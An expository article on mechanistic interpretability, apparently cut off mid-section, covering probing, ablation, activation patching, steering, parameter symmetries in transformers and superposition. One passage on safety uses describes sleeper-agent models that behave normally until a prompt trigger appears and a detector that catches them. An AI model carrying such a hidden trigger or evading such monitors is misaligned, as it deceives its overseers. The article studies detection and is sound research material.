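# Why parameter coordinates may be the wrong basis for locating model behaviors

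## What it means to locate a behavior in a neural network

Localization is the attempt to find which parts of a trained neural network are responsible for a particular behavior, such as refusing a dangerous request or completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". It is a large part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies a network's internal computations as well as its inputs and outputs. Researchers typically attribute a behavior to a neuron, an attention head, a layer or a small set of individual weights, but they disagree about whether these are the right units to use. These units reflect one way of storing the network as a list of numbers, and a different list could compute exactly the same function.

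*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) defines localization as finding which parts of a network matter for a chosen behavior, and leaves aside what those parts compute. It defines a behavior as a dataset of input-output pairs. A neuron that matters for verb agreement in a dataset of short template sentences may matter much less in a novel.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the disputed cases concern language models, and nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every possible next token. For each position in the text, it keeps one vector, called the residual stream. The vector starts as a learned representation of the token, and each layer adds its output to the vector. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use because it is small, the vector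 has 768 entries.

Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions, through several attention heads that work in parallel. A head has four matrices of weights. Write $h_t$ for the residual stream at position $t$. The query matrix turns it into a query $W_Q h_t$, and the key and value matrices turn the stream at every position $s$ into a key $W_K h_s$ and a value $W_V h_s$. The dot product of a query and a key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then averages the values with those weights, and the output matrix $W_O$ converts the average into a vector that the head adds to the stream:

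$$A_{ts} = \operatorname{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{(W_Q h_t)^\top (W_K h_s)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} A_{ts}\, W_V h_s .$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of a query. Queries and keys determine which positions the head takes information from, and values and outputs determine what it passes on. The matrices affect the result only through the products $W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_O W_V$. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for finding and changing behaviors, treats these QK and OV products as the two working units of a head.

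The second block is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which handles each position separately:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_2\, \sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2 .$$

The matrix $W_1$ expands the stream into a longer hidden vector (3,072 entries in GPT-2 Small), and each entry is a neuron. A nonlinear function $\sigma$ then acts on each entry separately. One example is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Finally, $W_2$ brings the result back to the original size. As is common in interpretability work, both formulas omit layer normalization, which rescales the stream before each block. Many newer models, including Llama 3, also give the MLP a third matrix that acts as a gate.

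### Parameters, activations and directions

One can describe a neural network by its parameters, the weights that training has fixed and that stay the same for every input, or by its activations, the vectors that its layers compute on a given input. A neuron appears in both descriptions. Its activation is one number per token, and its parameters in GPT-2 Small are a row of 768 incoming weights in $W_1$, a column of 768 outgoing weights in $W_2$, and a bias. Setting its activation to zero on every input has the same effect as deleting its outgoing weights, so a claim about a neuron is also a claim about parameters, even when the experiment behind it involved only activations.

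(Usage varies. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, apply "neuron" to any single entry of an activation vector, including entries of the residual stream. The narrower sense, a hidden unit of an MLP, is the one that has weights of its own on both sides.)

A single entry of a vector, as the network stores or computes it, is a coordinate. A direction is a weighted combination of coordinates, which Mueller and colleagues write as

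$$d = \alpha\, a_i + \beta\, a_j + \dots$$

where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are activations. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ appear nowhere in the network, so the analyst has to supply them, usually by training a further model. A subspace is what several directions span together. A group of neurons spans a subspace too, one that lines up with the coordinates. These distinctions affect how one can search. With $n$ neurons there are $n$ single candidates and $2^n$ groups, a hopeless number in practice but a finite one, whereas the directions form a continuum that nobody can go through one by one. All three terms carry over to parameter space, where one weight is a coordinate and a direction is a pattern of simultaneous changes to many weights.

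### Three claims and the experiments behind them

A claim that truthfulness is "in" sixteen attention heads might mean that the heads carry information about truth, that the model uses them when it produces true answers, or that altering them makes the answers more or less true. Different experiments test each of these interpretations.

Probing tests whether a network's activations contain particular information. Researchers record activations on many labeled inputs and train a small classifier, usually a linear one, to predict the labels. High accuracy shows that a classifier can extract the information, but not that any later part of the network does. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes decodability as "a property of a reader". Even the conclusion that a classifier can extract the information needs a control, because a flexible enough probe can learn arbitrary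 labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, recommends training the same probe on random labels and reporting the gap in accuracy.

To find out whether the network uses a part, one has to interfere with it. Ablation replaces the part's activation with zero or with its average over a dataset. Researchers can also ablate a direction $w$, by subtracting from the activation $h$ its component along $w$:

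$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w .$$

If removing part of a network makes a behavior worse, that part contributed to the behavior. The part may have contributed even if nothing changes, since other components sometimes compensate for a missing attention head and the same information may exist in several places.

Activation patching disturbs the network less, because it inserts values that the network computed on another input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates it with landmarks. Researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store one component's activation. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replace that component's activation with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are.

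Steering and weight editing go straight for the third claim. Steering adds a vector to an activation while the model runs, $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and $v$ is often the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. Weight editing changes the stored parameters, so the change lasts. The two are closer than they look. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, point out that adding a rank-one matrix $b a^\top$ to a weight matrix $W$ gives

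$$(W + b a^\top)\, o = W o + (a^\top o)\, b ,$$

which amounts to steering along $b$ with a strength that depends on the input $o$. A successful edit shows that an edit at this spot can work. It does not show, as *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) notes, whether the same change would have been possible elsewhere in the network.

### A network with three hidden units

Some of the three claims can be true while others are false, even in a network small enough to check by hand. Makelov and colleagues describe a network that takes a single number $x$ as input, computes three hidden values $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$, which always equals $x$.

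| Hidden unit | Can a probe recover $x$ from it? | Does ablating it to zero change the output? | Does setting it to a new value change the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | yes | no | no |
| $h_2$ | no | no | yes |
| $h_3$ | yes | yes | yes |

When the input is 5, changing $h_2$ from 0 to 3 raises the output to 11, even though the network doesn't use $h_2$ on any input. A probe on $h_1$ is perfectly accurate, but we learn nothing from it about how the network computes its answer. Only $h_3$ satisfies all three claims.

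Patching along a direction instead of a single unit can mislead. If we patch along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, from a run on the input 2 into a run on the input 5, the hidden values become $(3.5, -1.5, 5)$ and the output becomes 2, the same as if we had patched $h_3$. The patch changes the output because it transfers variation in $h_1$, which has no connection to the output, to $h_2$, which is normally inactive. Patching alone would wrongly suggest that the network holds its input along this direction.

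In this network, whether $h_3$ or the diagonal direction counts as the real location depends on the choice of axes. The hidden layer has no nonlinearity, so rotating its axes and adjusting the weights to match leaves every output unchanged. After a suitable rotation, the diagonal direction is itself a coordinate that carries the signal, and the old $h_3$ is a mixture of a disconnected unit and a silent one. Makelov and colleagues concede this for the toy network but not for the illusions they found in GPT-2 Small, where a comparable rotation would have to mix activations from different components of the model.

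### The same gaps in language models

In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) looked in Google's Gemma 3 4B for a representation of whether a gain or loss is settled or still open, a distinction from behavioral economics that affects how much risk people take next. They used 756 pairs of prompts to compute a direction at layer 18 that separated settled from open outcomes, including on prompts not used to fit it. They then steered the model along this direction at five strengths while it chose wagers. The median change in the wager was zero at every strength.

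The most natural interpretation is that the model represents the distinction without using it to choose, but a null result can also mean that the steering was too weak. When Walsh and Barkett asked the model outright whether an outcome was settled, steering only raised the share of "settled" answers from 14 to about 20 percent, so the direction had little effect even on answers about the concept it encoded. Steering failed more clearly in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, where a check fixed in advance should have changed the model's answer but did so in none of 400 cases. The paper therefore draws no conclusions from its steering results.

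In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) decomposed a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct using a sparse autoencoder, a separate model that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They ranked these directions once by how closely each aligned with the probe and again by how strongly the model's true-or-false answer responded to each. Only 12 directions appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Ablating sixteen directions that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 percent of the answers, compared with 6 percent for directions that only the probe favored and 1 percent for random ones. Ablating 54 shared directions flipped 27 percent. On held-out statements, the contrast shrank to about 12 percent against 8.5. In this case, the information the probe reads only partly overlaps with the information the model uses. Almost all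 the flips went from "true" to "false", whichever was correct, so the experiment found directions that influence the answer rather than directions that control honesty.

### What safety work wants from a location

People working on AI safety may want to locate a behavior so that they can monitor a model for signs of deception, remove a dangerous capability, protect a trained refusal from being lost in later training, or change a tendency directly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also hope to see reasoning steps that a model does not put into words.

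These purposes require different claims. Monitoring may require only that activations carry information about the behavior. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The detector used a direction computed from the difference in activations between a "yes" and a "no" to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. It separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly, and nobody had to know whether the model itself used that direction. Wang and Veitch set a stricter standard. To establish that a few heads suffice for monitoring truthfulness, they argue, one would have to show that those heads are the only location, or at least a necessary one, because changes elsewhere could alter the behavior unnoticed. Which standard applies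 depends on whether the monitor has to work on one fixed model or keep working as the model changes.

Deleting part of a network removes a capability only if the model uses that part for the capability and no other part takes over. A readable signal in that part is not enough. Protecting a capability requires knowing which weights must not change. Someone who only wants to change a behavior can, in principle, do so without establishing the first two claims, as long as the change works on new inputs and leaves everything else unchanged.

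A behavior's location in a network can be defined in five ways. The most direct is to name weights, neurons and attention heads, which are the network's existing coordinates. Arora and colleagues do this when they trace behaviors through individual MLP neurons. The second is to look for directions in activation space, because models seem to represent more features than they have neurons. The third is to divide the parameters into components, which are vectors in parameter space that add up to the full set of weights, each meant to capture one mechanism. The fourth is to stop naming parts of the stored network and use only quantities that are the same for every equivalent way of writing the network, such as the OV product of an attention head. The fifth is to keep the coordinates but train the network under constraints, such as forcing most of its weights to zero, so that single neurons and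 weights become meaningful.

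## The first argument against coordinates: many weight settings compute the same function

Claims about individual weights and neurons depend on the list of numbers in which a network is stored. Write $\theta$ for that list and $f_\theta$ for the function the network computes. A function-preserving transformation, or parameter symmetry, is an invertible map $g$ that turns one list into another without changing any output:

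$$f_{g(\theta)}(x) = f_\theta(x) \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ and every input } x .$$

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), also covers looser symmetries, which preserve only the average loss or only the outputs on one batch of data. The strict symmetries follow from the architecture alone, so one can write them down without looking at the trained weights. The rotation that turned a misleading diagonal into a coordinate in the three-unit network of Makelov and colleagues was a strict symmetry.

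### Neurons can change places, size and sign

Take the MLP from the previous section, $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. To reorder its neurons, which correspond to rows of $W_1$ and columns of $W_2$, choose a permutation matrix $P$ and replace $W_1$ by $PW_1$, $b_1$ by $Pb_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2P^\top$. Because $\sigma$ applies the same function to each entry separately, $\sigma(Pz) = P\sigma(z)$, and so

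$$W_2 P^\top \sigma(P W_1 h + P b_1) + b_2 = W_2 P^\top P\, \sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2 = W_2\, \sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2 .$$

A single MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, with its 3,072 neurons, has $3072!$ equivalent orderings, a number with more than 9,000 digits.

The derivation used only one property of $\sigma$, and *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (Lim, Putterman and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule. If two invertible matrices $A$ and $B$ satisfy $\sigma(Az) = B\sigma(z)$ for all $z$, then replacing $W_1$ with $AW_1$, $b_1$ with $Ab_1$, and $W_2$ with $W_2B^{-1}$ leaves the network's function unchanged. How much an MLP's weights can vary without changing its function therefore depends on its nonlinearity.

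ReLU satisfies $\text{relu}(cz) = c\,\text{relu}(z)$ for any positive $c$, so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ leaves the network's function unchanged. For tanh, $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, so flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights also changes nothing. GELU, the smooth relative of ReLU that GPT-2 uses, has neither property. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) points out that this leaves only reordering neurons. In a gated MLP like Llama 3's, each hidden value is the product of a gate, which passes through the nonlinearity, and a second number, which does not. One can therefore multiply the weights that produce the second number by any nonzero $c$, positive or negative, and divide the outgoing weights by $c$.

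Rescaling looks harmless, but it is enough to change an answer to the question of which neuron matters most. Consider a network with one input and two hidden neurons:

$$f(x) = 4\cdot\text{relu}(0.5x) + 1\cdot\text{relu}(-2x).$$

This is just $2|x|$. Neuron A, on the left, handles positive inputs and neuron B handles negative ones. B has the larger incoming weight, 2 against 0.5 in absolute value. Now multiply A's incoming weight by 8 and divide its outgoing weight by 8:

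$$f(x) = 0.5\cdot\text{relu}(4x) + 1\cdot\text{relu}(-2x).$$

The function is still $2|x|$, but A now has the largest incoming weight. Pruning the smallest incoming weight destroys the right half of the function in the first version and the left half in the second. Ranking neurons by activation has the same problem, because A's activation at $x = 3$ changes from 1.5 to 12. Rankings by gradient can change as well. In both versions, however, the incoming weight times the outgoing weight has size 2 for each neuron, and ablating all of A removes $2x$ from the output at positive $x$.

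### Inside an attention head, almost any change of axes will do

An attention head has no nonlinearity that acts on single entries of its queries, keys or values. The softmax acts only on dot products of queries and keys. Let $\Lambda$ be any invertible matrix of the head's size, replace $W_Q$ by $\Lambda W_Q$, and replace $W_K$ by $\Lambda^{-\top} W_K$, where $\Lambda^{-\top}$ is the transposed inverse. Then

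$$(\Lambda W_Q h_t)^\top (\Lambda^{-\top} W_K h_s) = h_t^\top W_Q^\top \Lambda^\top \Lambda^{-\top} W_K h_s = (W_Q h_t)^\top (W_K h_s).$$

The value and output matrices have the same freedom. Replacing $W_V$ by $M W_V$ and $W_O$ by $W_O M^{-1}$ leaves the head's output unchanged, because the head only averages its values, so $M$ passes through the average and cancels against its inverse. Queries and values in GPT-2 Small have 64 entries each, so $\Lambda$ and $M$ each contain $64^2 = 4{,}096$ numbers, which can be chosen freely as long as both matrices are invertible. Whole heads can also be reordered, because the layer adds up their outputs.

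Adding the same number to all of a softmax's inputs doesn't change its output, a symmetry that Zhao and colleagues also list. In GPT-2, each attention head adds a learned bias of 64 numbers to its keys. For a given query, this bias shifts every score by the same amount, so changing those numbers has no effect on the model's output.

Suppose a head has two-dimensional queries and keys, with $q = k = (1, 0)$ on some input. Leaving out the usual division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, the score is 1. Deleting coordinate 1 leaves a score of 0, and deleting coordinate 2 leaves it at 1, so coordinate 1 appears to be the entire mechanism. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees turns them into $(0.71, 0.71)$ and keeps the score at 1, but deleting either coordinate now leaves a score of 0.5.

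Rotation isn't even the worst case. With

$$\Lambda = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad q = (2, 1), \qquad k = (2, -3),$$

the score is $4 - 3 = 1$ once more, and deleting coordinate 1 leaves $-3$. The three versions of this head behave identically on every input, while the same ablation returns 0, 0.5 or $-3$.

Many current models have much less of this freedom, because they use rotary position encoding (RoPE). RoPE groups the entries of queries and keys into pairs, each pair spanning a plane, and rotates each plane by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different frequency for each plane. A score between tokens at distance $\tau$ becomes $q^\top R(\tau)\, k$, where $R(\tau)$ collects those rotations. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, work out what remains. If we change queries by $\Lambda$ and keys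 by $\Lambda'$, every score survives only if

$$\Lambda^\top R(\tau)\, \Lambda' = R(\tau) \quad \text{for all } \tau .$$

At $\tau = 0$ there is no rotation, so $\Lambda' = \Lambda^{-\top}$, as before. Substituting this back gives $R(\tau)\Lambda' = \Lambda' R(\tau)$, so $\Lambda'$ must commute with every rotation that RoPE applies. When the frequencies all differ, the only invertible matrices that do this rotate and rescale each plane separately. We can therefore scale a plane by $c$ in the queries if we scale it by $1/c$ in the keys, and we can rotate it by the same angle in both.

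For a head of length 64, RoPE reduces the freedom in the queries and keys from 4,096 numbers to 64. The 45-degree rotation in the example is still allowed if the two coordinates share a plane, but the change that left $-3$ is not. With RoPE, unlike in plain attention, each plane's contribution to the score is the same in every equivalent version of the head, even though the two coordinates inside the plane can still mix. Values and outputs keep all their freedom because RoPE doesn't act on them.

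### One rotation for the whole residual stream

In most newer models, the normalization step before each block is RMSNorm, which divides the residual stream vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h}{\text{rms}(h)}, \qquad \text{rms}(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i h_i^2}\, .$$

A rotation $O$ leaves the length of $h$ unchanged, so $\text{rms}(Oh) = \text{rms}(h)$, and rotating before the division gives the same result as rotating after it. Only the gains break this symmetry, because they scale each axis differently. But the next matrix $W$ multiplies the result directly, so one can replace $W$ with $W\,\text{diag}(\gamma)$ and set all the gains to 1.

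After that, multiply every matrix that adds to the stream (the token embedding, $W_O$ and $W_2$) by $O$ on the left, along with any output biases, and every matrix that takes the stream as input ($W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$, $W_1$ and the final matrix that computes token scores) by $O^\top$ on the right. Each input matrix then computes exactly what it did before:

$$W O^\top \frac{Oh}{\text{rms}(Oh)} = W \frac{h}{\text{rms}(h)} .$$

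Theus and colleagues credit this observation to Ashkboos and colleagues, who used it in 2024 to compress language models. The same $O$ has to serve every layer, since each layer adds its output to a vector that earlier layers helped to build. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) shows that each layer could have its own rotation if the architecture included an extra rotation in the skip connections. (Some models use one matrix both to embed tokens and to score them. Folding the last gains into it requires storing two separate copies.)

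Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of the entries and so singles out the direction $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* therefore allows only rotations that keep this direction fixed. This is a small restriction, since in 768 dimensions it leaves 293,761 of the 294,528 independent angles. Theus and colleagues recover the full set of rotations by rewriting LayerNorm as a subtraction followed by RMSNorm and absorbing the subtraction into neighboring weights. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) note in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that this rewriting changes the model's parameterization, so the full symmetry holds strictly only for RMSNorm networks.

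The rotation changes nearly every weight in a transformer, because every large matrix takes input from the residual stream or adds output to it. For example, an MLP neuron with 768 incoming weights $w$ has weights $wO^\top$ after the rotation. We can choose $O$ so that 767 of these are zero, and the neuron's activation will still be the same on every input. Which incoming weight matters most therefore depends on the axes chosen for the residual stream.

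### What each freedom does to a claim about location

| Part of a transformer | Changes that preserve the function | Units that survive |
|---|---|---|
| MLP with GELU | reorder neurons | neurons, with their scale and sign |
| MLP with ReLU | reorder neurons; rescale each by a positive factor | neurons, without a fixed scale |
| MLP with tanh (rare today) | reorder neurons; flip signs | neurons, up to sign |
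| Gated MLP | reorder neurons; rescale the ungated branch by any nonzero factor | neurons, without a fixed scale or sign |
| Attention heads as wholes | reorder heads | heads |
| Queries and keys, without RoPE | any invertible change of axes | the query-key product of each head |
| Queries and keys, with RoPE | a rotation and a rescaling in each plane | the contribution of each plane |
| Values and outputs | any invertible change of axes | the value-output product of each head |
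| Residual stream, RMSNorm with gains folded in | any rotation or reflection, shared by all layers | lengths and angles of stream vectors |
| Residual stream, LayerNorm with gains folded in | rotations that fix $(1, \dots, 1)$; all of them after rewriting as RMSNorm | lengths and angles of centered stream vectors |

Reordering does the least damage. "Neuron 1,204 in layer 5" specifies a position, and if the neuron moves, one can still recognize it by its weights and the inputs that activate it. A sign flip causes slightly more trouble, because an activation that rose in response to French text now falls. Scaling is worse because, although one can still ablate the same neuron, it disrupts any claim that compares magnitudes, such as a list of the top 1 percent of weights. Rotation makes each new coordinate a mixture of the old ones, so no relabeling can recover the original units.

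The argument is therefore stronger against some coordinates than others. MLP neurons and attention heads remain intact under every transformation in the table, while individual weights and single entries of the residual stream or of query, key and value vectors do not.

### The argument in its general form

Suppose some quantity $C$, computed from the parameters, really is a property of the function. Then it depends on $\theta$ only through $f_\theta$, say $C(\theta) = c(f_\theta)$, and for any function-preserving $g$

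$$C(g(\theta)) = c(f_{g(\theta)}) = c(f_\theta) = C(\theta).$$

So if a quantity changes under $g$, it isn't a property of the function. Yao and colleagues prove a version of this for claims about activations. They divide a claim into a procedure that finds an object and a statement about that object. The statement has to be invariant, but the object only has to be equivariant, meaning that it changes with the transformation in a known way. "Some neuron in layer 5 responds to French" passes this test when neurons are reordered, but "neuron 1,204 responds to French" fails it.

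Where in the network one measures also matters. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change the cosine similarity between two vectors in it, and neither does changing the axes inside a head. But changing the axes inside a head can change the cosine similarity between two keys. Yao and colleagues discuss KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys that have high cosine similarity to other keys. Two weight settings that compute the same function can lead KeyDiff to discard different tokens, even with RoPE, because the planes that RoPE rotates can be stretched by different amounts. They don't dispute that KeyDiff works well, but they object to using the geometry of the keys to explain why.

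The argument's weak point is its premise that a behavior's location should depend only on the function the network computes. Read literally, the definition of a function-preserving transformation allows maps between any two weight settings with the same outputs, even if one uses a lookup table and the other calculates the answers. If location had to stay the same under all such maps, no claim about mechanism could be true. Rosario Freytes (2026) argues along these lines in *Architecture Before the Formula* that an operation's role in a computation depends not only on its input-output function but also on what produces its inputs and what uses its outputs. The argument against coordinates is much more convincing for the specific changes in the table, because they leave the steps of the computation in place and change only the numbers that describe them.

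A second objection is that training produces one particular $\theta$, and its geometry is a fact about the trained model. Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that anyone who extends a claim about that geometry beyond a single training run first needs evidence that the geometry recurs across random seeds and training runs.

Training does settle some of the freedom by itself. Weight decay, which penalizes the sum of squared weights, tends to balance the incoming and outgoing weights of a ReLU neuron, as Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, mention in their review of earlier work. In the $2|x|$ network, the penalty is smallest when all four weights have size $\sqrt{2}$, and then neither neuron outranks the other. But a rotation leaves the sum of squares unchanged, so weight decay cannot pick out one set of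 axes. (The popular optimizer Adam can, since its updates depend on the axes.)

The function a model computes does not determine how the model will change if someone trains it further. Consider a neuron that computes $a \cdot \text{relu}(wx)$. A small step of gradient descent changes $a$ in proportion to $w$ and $w$ in proportion to $a$, so the slope $aw$ changes in proportion to $a^2 + w^2$. That sum is 16.25 for $4\cdot\text{relu}(0.5x)$ and 5 for $2\cdot\text{relu}(x)$. The two neurons compute the same function, but the slope of the first changes more than three times as fast on the same data. Rosario Freytes reaches the same conclusion for attention models, finding that two models that compute the same function now may not after further training. Whether a trained refusal will survive fine-tuning therefore depends partly on the particular weights.

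### How far the function determines the neurons

A list of ways to change the weights without changing the function may be incomplete. Classical work starts instead from two networks that compute the same function and studies how different their weights can be.

In 1992, Héctor Sussmann studied when two networks compute the same function if each has a single output and one hidden layer of tanh neurons. According to *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso* (2020), he proved that such networks differ only in the order of their hidden neurons and by sign flips, provided both are minimal, meaning that no network with fewer hidden neurons computes the same function. Charles Fefferman extended the result to deep tanh networks with generic weights, meaning weights without special coincidences among them. According to *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability*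 (2020), his proof extends the network's function to complex inputs, where tanh has singularities, and recovers the architecture, weights and biases from the pattern of singularities.

ReLU networks are messier. The identity

$$x = \text{relu}(x) - \text{relu}(-x) = \text{relu}(x+1) - \text{relu}(-x-1) - 1$$

shows two neurons that jointly compute a straight line. The point at which one switches off and the other on can slide anywhere without affecting the output, and neither reordering nor rescaling produces that change. Zhao and colleagues report a proof by Petzka and colleagues (2020) that two-layer ReLU networks have no such hidden freedom unless two neurons switch at the same boundary. For deeper networks, Grigsby and colleagues (2023) showed that if every layer is wider than the input, a non-negligible share of weight settings has no hidden freedom either. In their experiments, that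 share grew with width and shrank with depth.

Deng and colleagues have proved that, among quasianalytic maps of the whole parameter space, only reordering and positive rescaling preserve the function of a ReLU network, whether fully connected, convolutional or residual. Quasianalytic maps are so smooth that their behavior near one point determines them everywhere. This condition excludes the jumps between unrelated mechanisms. A particular network can still allow other weight changes that preserve its function, as the sliding pair does.

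It would be wrong to conclude that any nonlinearity pins neurons down. Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, work through networks whose neurons square their input. There,

$$x_1^2 + x_2^2 = \left(\frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt 2}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt 2}\right)^2,$$

so two neurons can rotate into each other, and only a matrix that combines all of them is well defined. Dong and Cheng also list what "generic" has to exclude in networks with rescaling freedom: neurons with zero incoming or outgoing weights, neurons that point the same way, and other linear dependence among them. Weights drawn at random would almost never have these defects. Trained weights are not random draws, though, and ReLU neurons that never activate are a familiar outcome of training.

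*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) proves that the heads' query-key and value-output products characterize an attention layer without RoPE, up to the order of the heads. Tran and colleagues prove the counterpart for RoPE, where the query and key weights can change only by a rotation and a rescaling in each plane if the layer is to compute the same function. Their theorem assumes that the matrices have full rank and that no two heads share the same attention pattern matrices. The second condition is necessary because one can split any head into two that attend identically and each contribute half the output. The attention rows in the table are therefore complete for a single generic layer, but Tran and colleagues know of no complete account for a whole deep model.

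These theorems support studying individual neurons. The function determines the hidden neurons up to order and sign in a generic tanh network, and up to order and scale in many ReLU networks. The theorems don't establish that a neuron means anything, since a neuron determined by the function can still respond to unrelated inputs.

### Lining up networks from separate training runs

Two networks trained from different random starts compute slightly different functions, so no symmetry maps one exactly onto the other. Researchers can still use the symmetries to ask whether both runs arrived at similar parts in different places. They transform one network without changing its function, average its weights with the other's, and check whether the mixture still works. The usual measure is the loss barrier,

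$$B = \max_{0 \le \lambda \le 1} \Big[ L\big(\lambda\theta_A + (1-\lambda)\theta_B\big) - \lambda L(\theta_A) - (1-\lambda) L(\theta_B) \Big],$$

where $L$ is the loss. If $B$ is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected.

Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that reordering neurons would generally be enough to connect networks in this way. A year later, *Git Re-Basin*, by Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, gave practical methods for finding the order and brought the barrier to zero for some modified image networks. Lim and colleagues instead removed the freedom to reorder neurons by holding some weights at fixed random values. Separately trained pairs of these networks mixed well without alignment, and better than ordinary networks did after *Git Re-Basin*. Both networks in a pair had the same fixed weights, which in effect gave their neurons common labels from the start.

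Transformers need more than reordering. Theus and colleagues trained small vision transformers on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and small GPT-2-style models on books, and then learned the alignment that made the mixture work best:

| Alignment | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Learned, with the residual stream only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
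| Learned, with the residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The gap between the last two rows is the best evidence here that the axes of the stream differ from run to run by a real rotation. Theus and colleagues also find that the rotation angles between two runs are spread evenly around the circle, and they take this to mean that the rotation is largely arbitrary. This is weaker evidence, because a large random reordering would produce a similar spread. The results for neurons and heads are more encouraging, because a simple comparison of weights already found their matches, and these hardly changed when Theus and colleagues then optimized the alignment.

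Tran and colleagues took trained six-layer models, froze everything except the first attention layer, and retrained that layer from different starting points. Matching the heads without aligning their internal axes left between 41 and 96 percent of the original barrier. Also aligning the axes within each head cut it to roughly 7 to 12 percent. Heads in the same position, with the same inputs, evidently end up with different internal coordinates.

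When Tran and colleagues retrained whole models, they could connect them only on small datasets. On ImageNet, WikiText-103 and two other large text collections, the barrier remained for every order of heads and random seed they tried. Larger models from separate runs may consist of different parts, or the search may have missed a better alignment. Tran and colleagues point out that there is generally no way to certify that an alignment is the best one.

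## The second argument against coordinates: models represent more features than they have neurons

Even where a network's function determines its neurons up to order and sign, a neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and the leading explanation for them is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so that the features have to share. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". (Nobody has a definition that satisfies everyone.)

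The idea came partly from work on word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words. Arora and colleagues argued in 2018 that the embedding of a word with several meanings is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for the separate meanings. For "tie", one of those vectors lies near words for clothing and another near words for sports results. It was hard to check whether networks do this, because nobody knew what features a trained network had. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues got around this by training very small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen.

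### Why sparse features can share dimensions

Their network receives a list $x$ of feature values, most of them zero on any given input. It compresses the list into a shorter vector $h$ and then tries to reconstruct it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Column $w_i$ of $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$. When all 20 features were always active, the trained network, which had 5 dimensions, represented the five most important features in orthogonal directions and dropped the other fifteen. As Elhage and colleagues made the features sparser, meaning active less often, the network represented more of them, in overlapping directions, but only when it included the ReLU.

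*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), considers a network with one dimension for two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. If the network stores only the first feature, its average squared error is $p$. It can instead store $h = x_1 - x_2$ and read the features back as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$. This is exact unless both features are active, in which case they cancel and the network misses both, so the average error is $2p^2$. Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower error whenever $p$ is below one half, and the error is fifty times smaller at $p = 0.01$. The ReLU is essential, because a linear readout of $h$ can explain at most half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

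### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest case that shows what goes wrong with coordinates has three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use them to represent red, green and blue:

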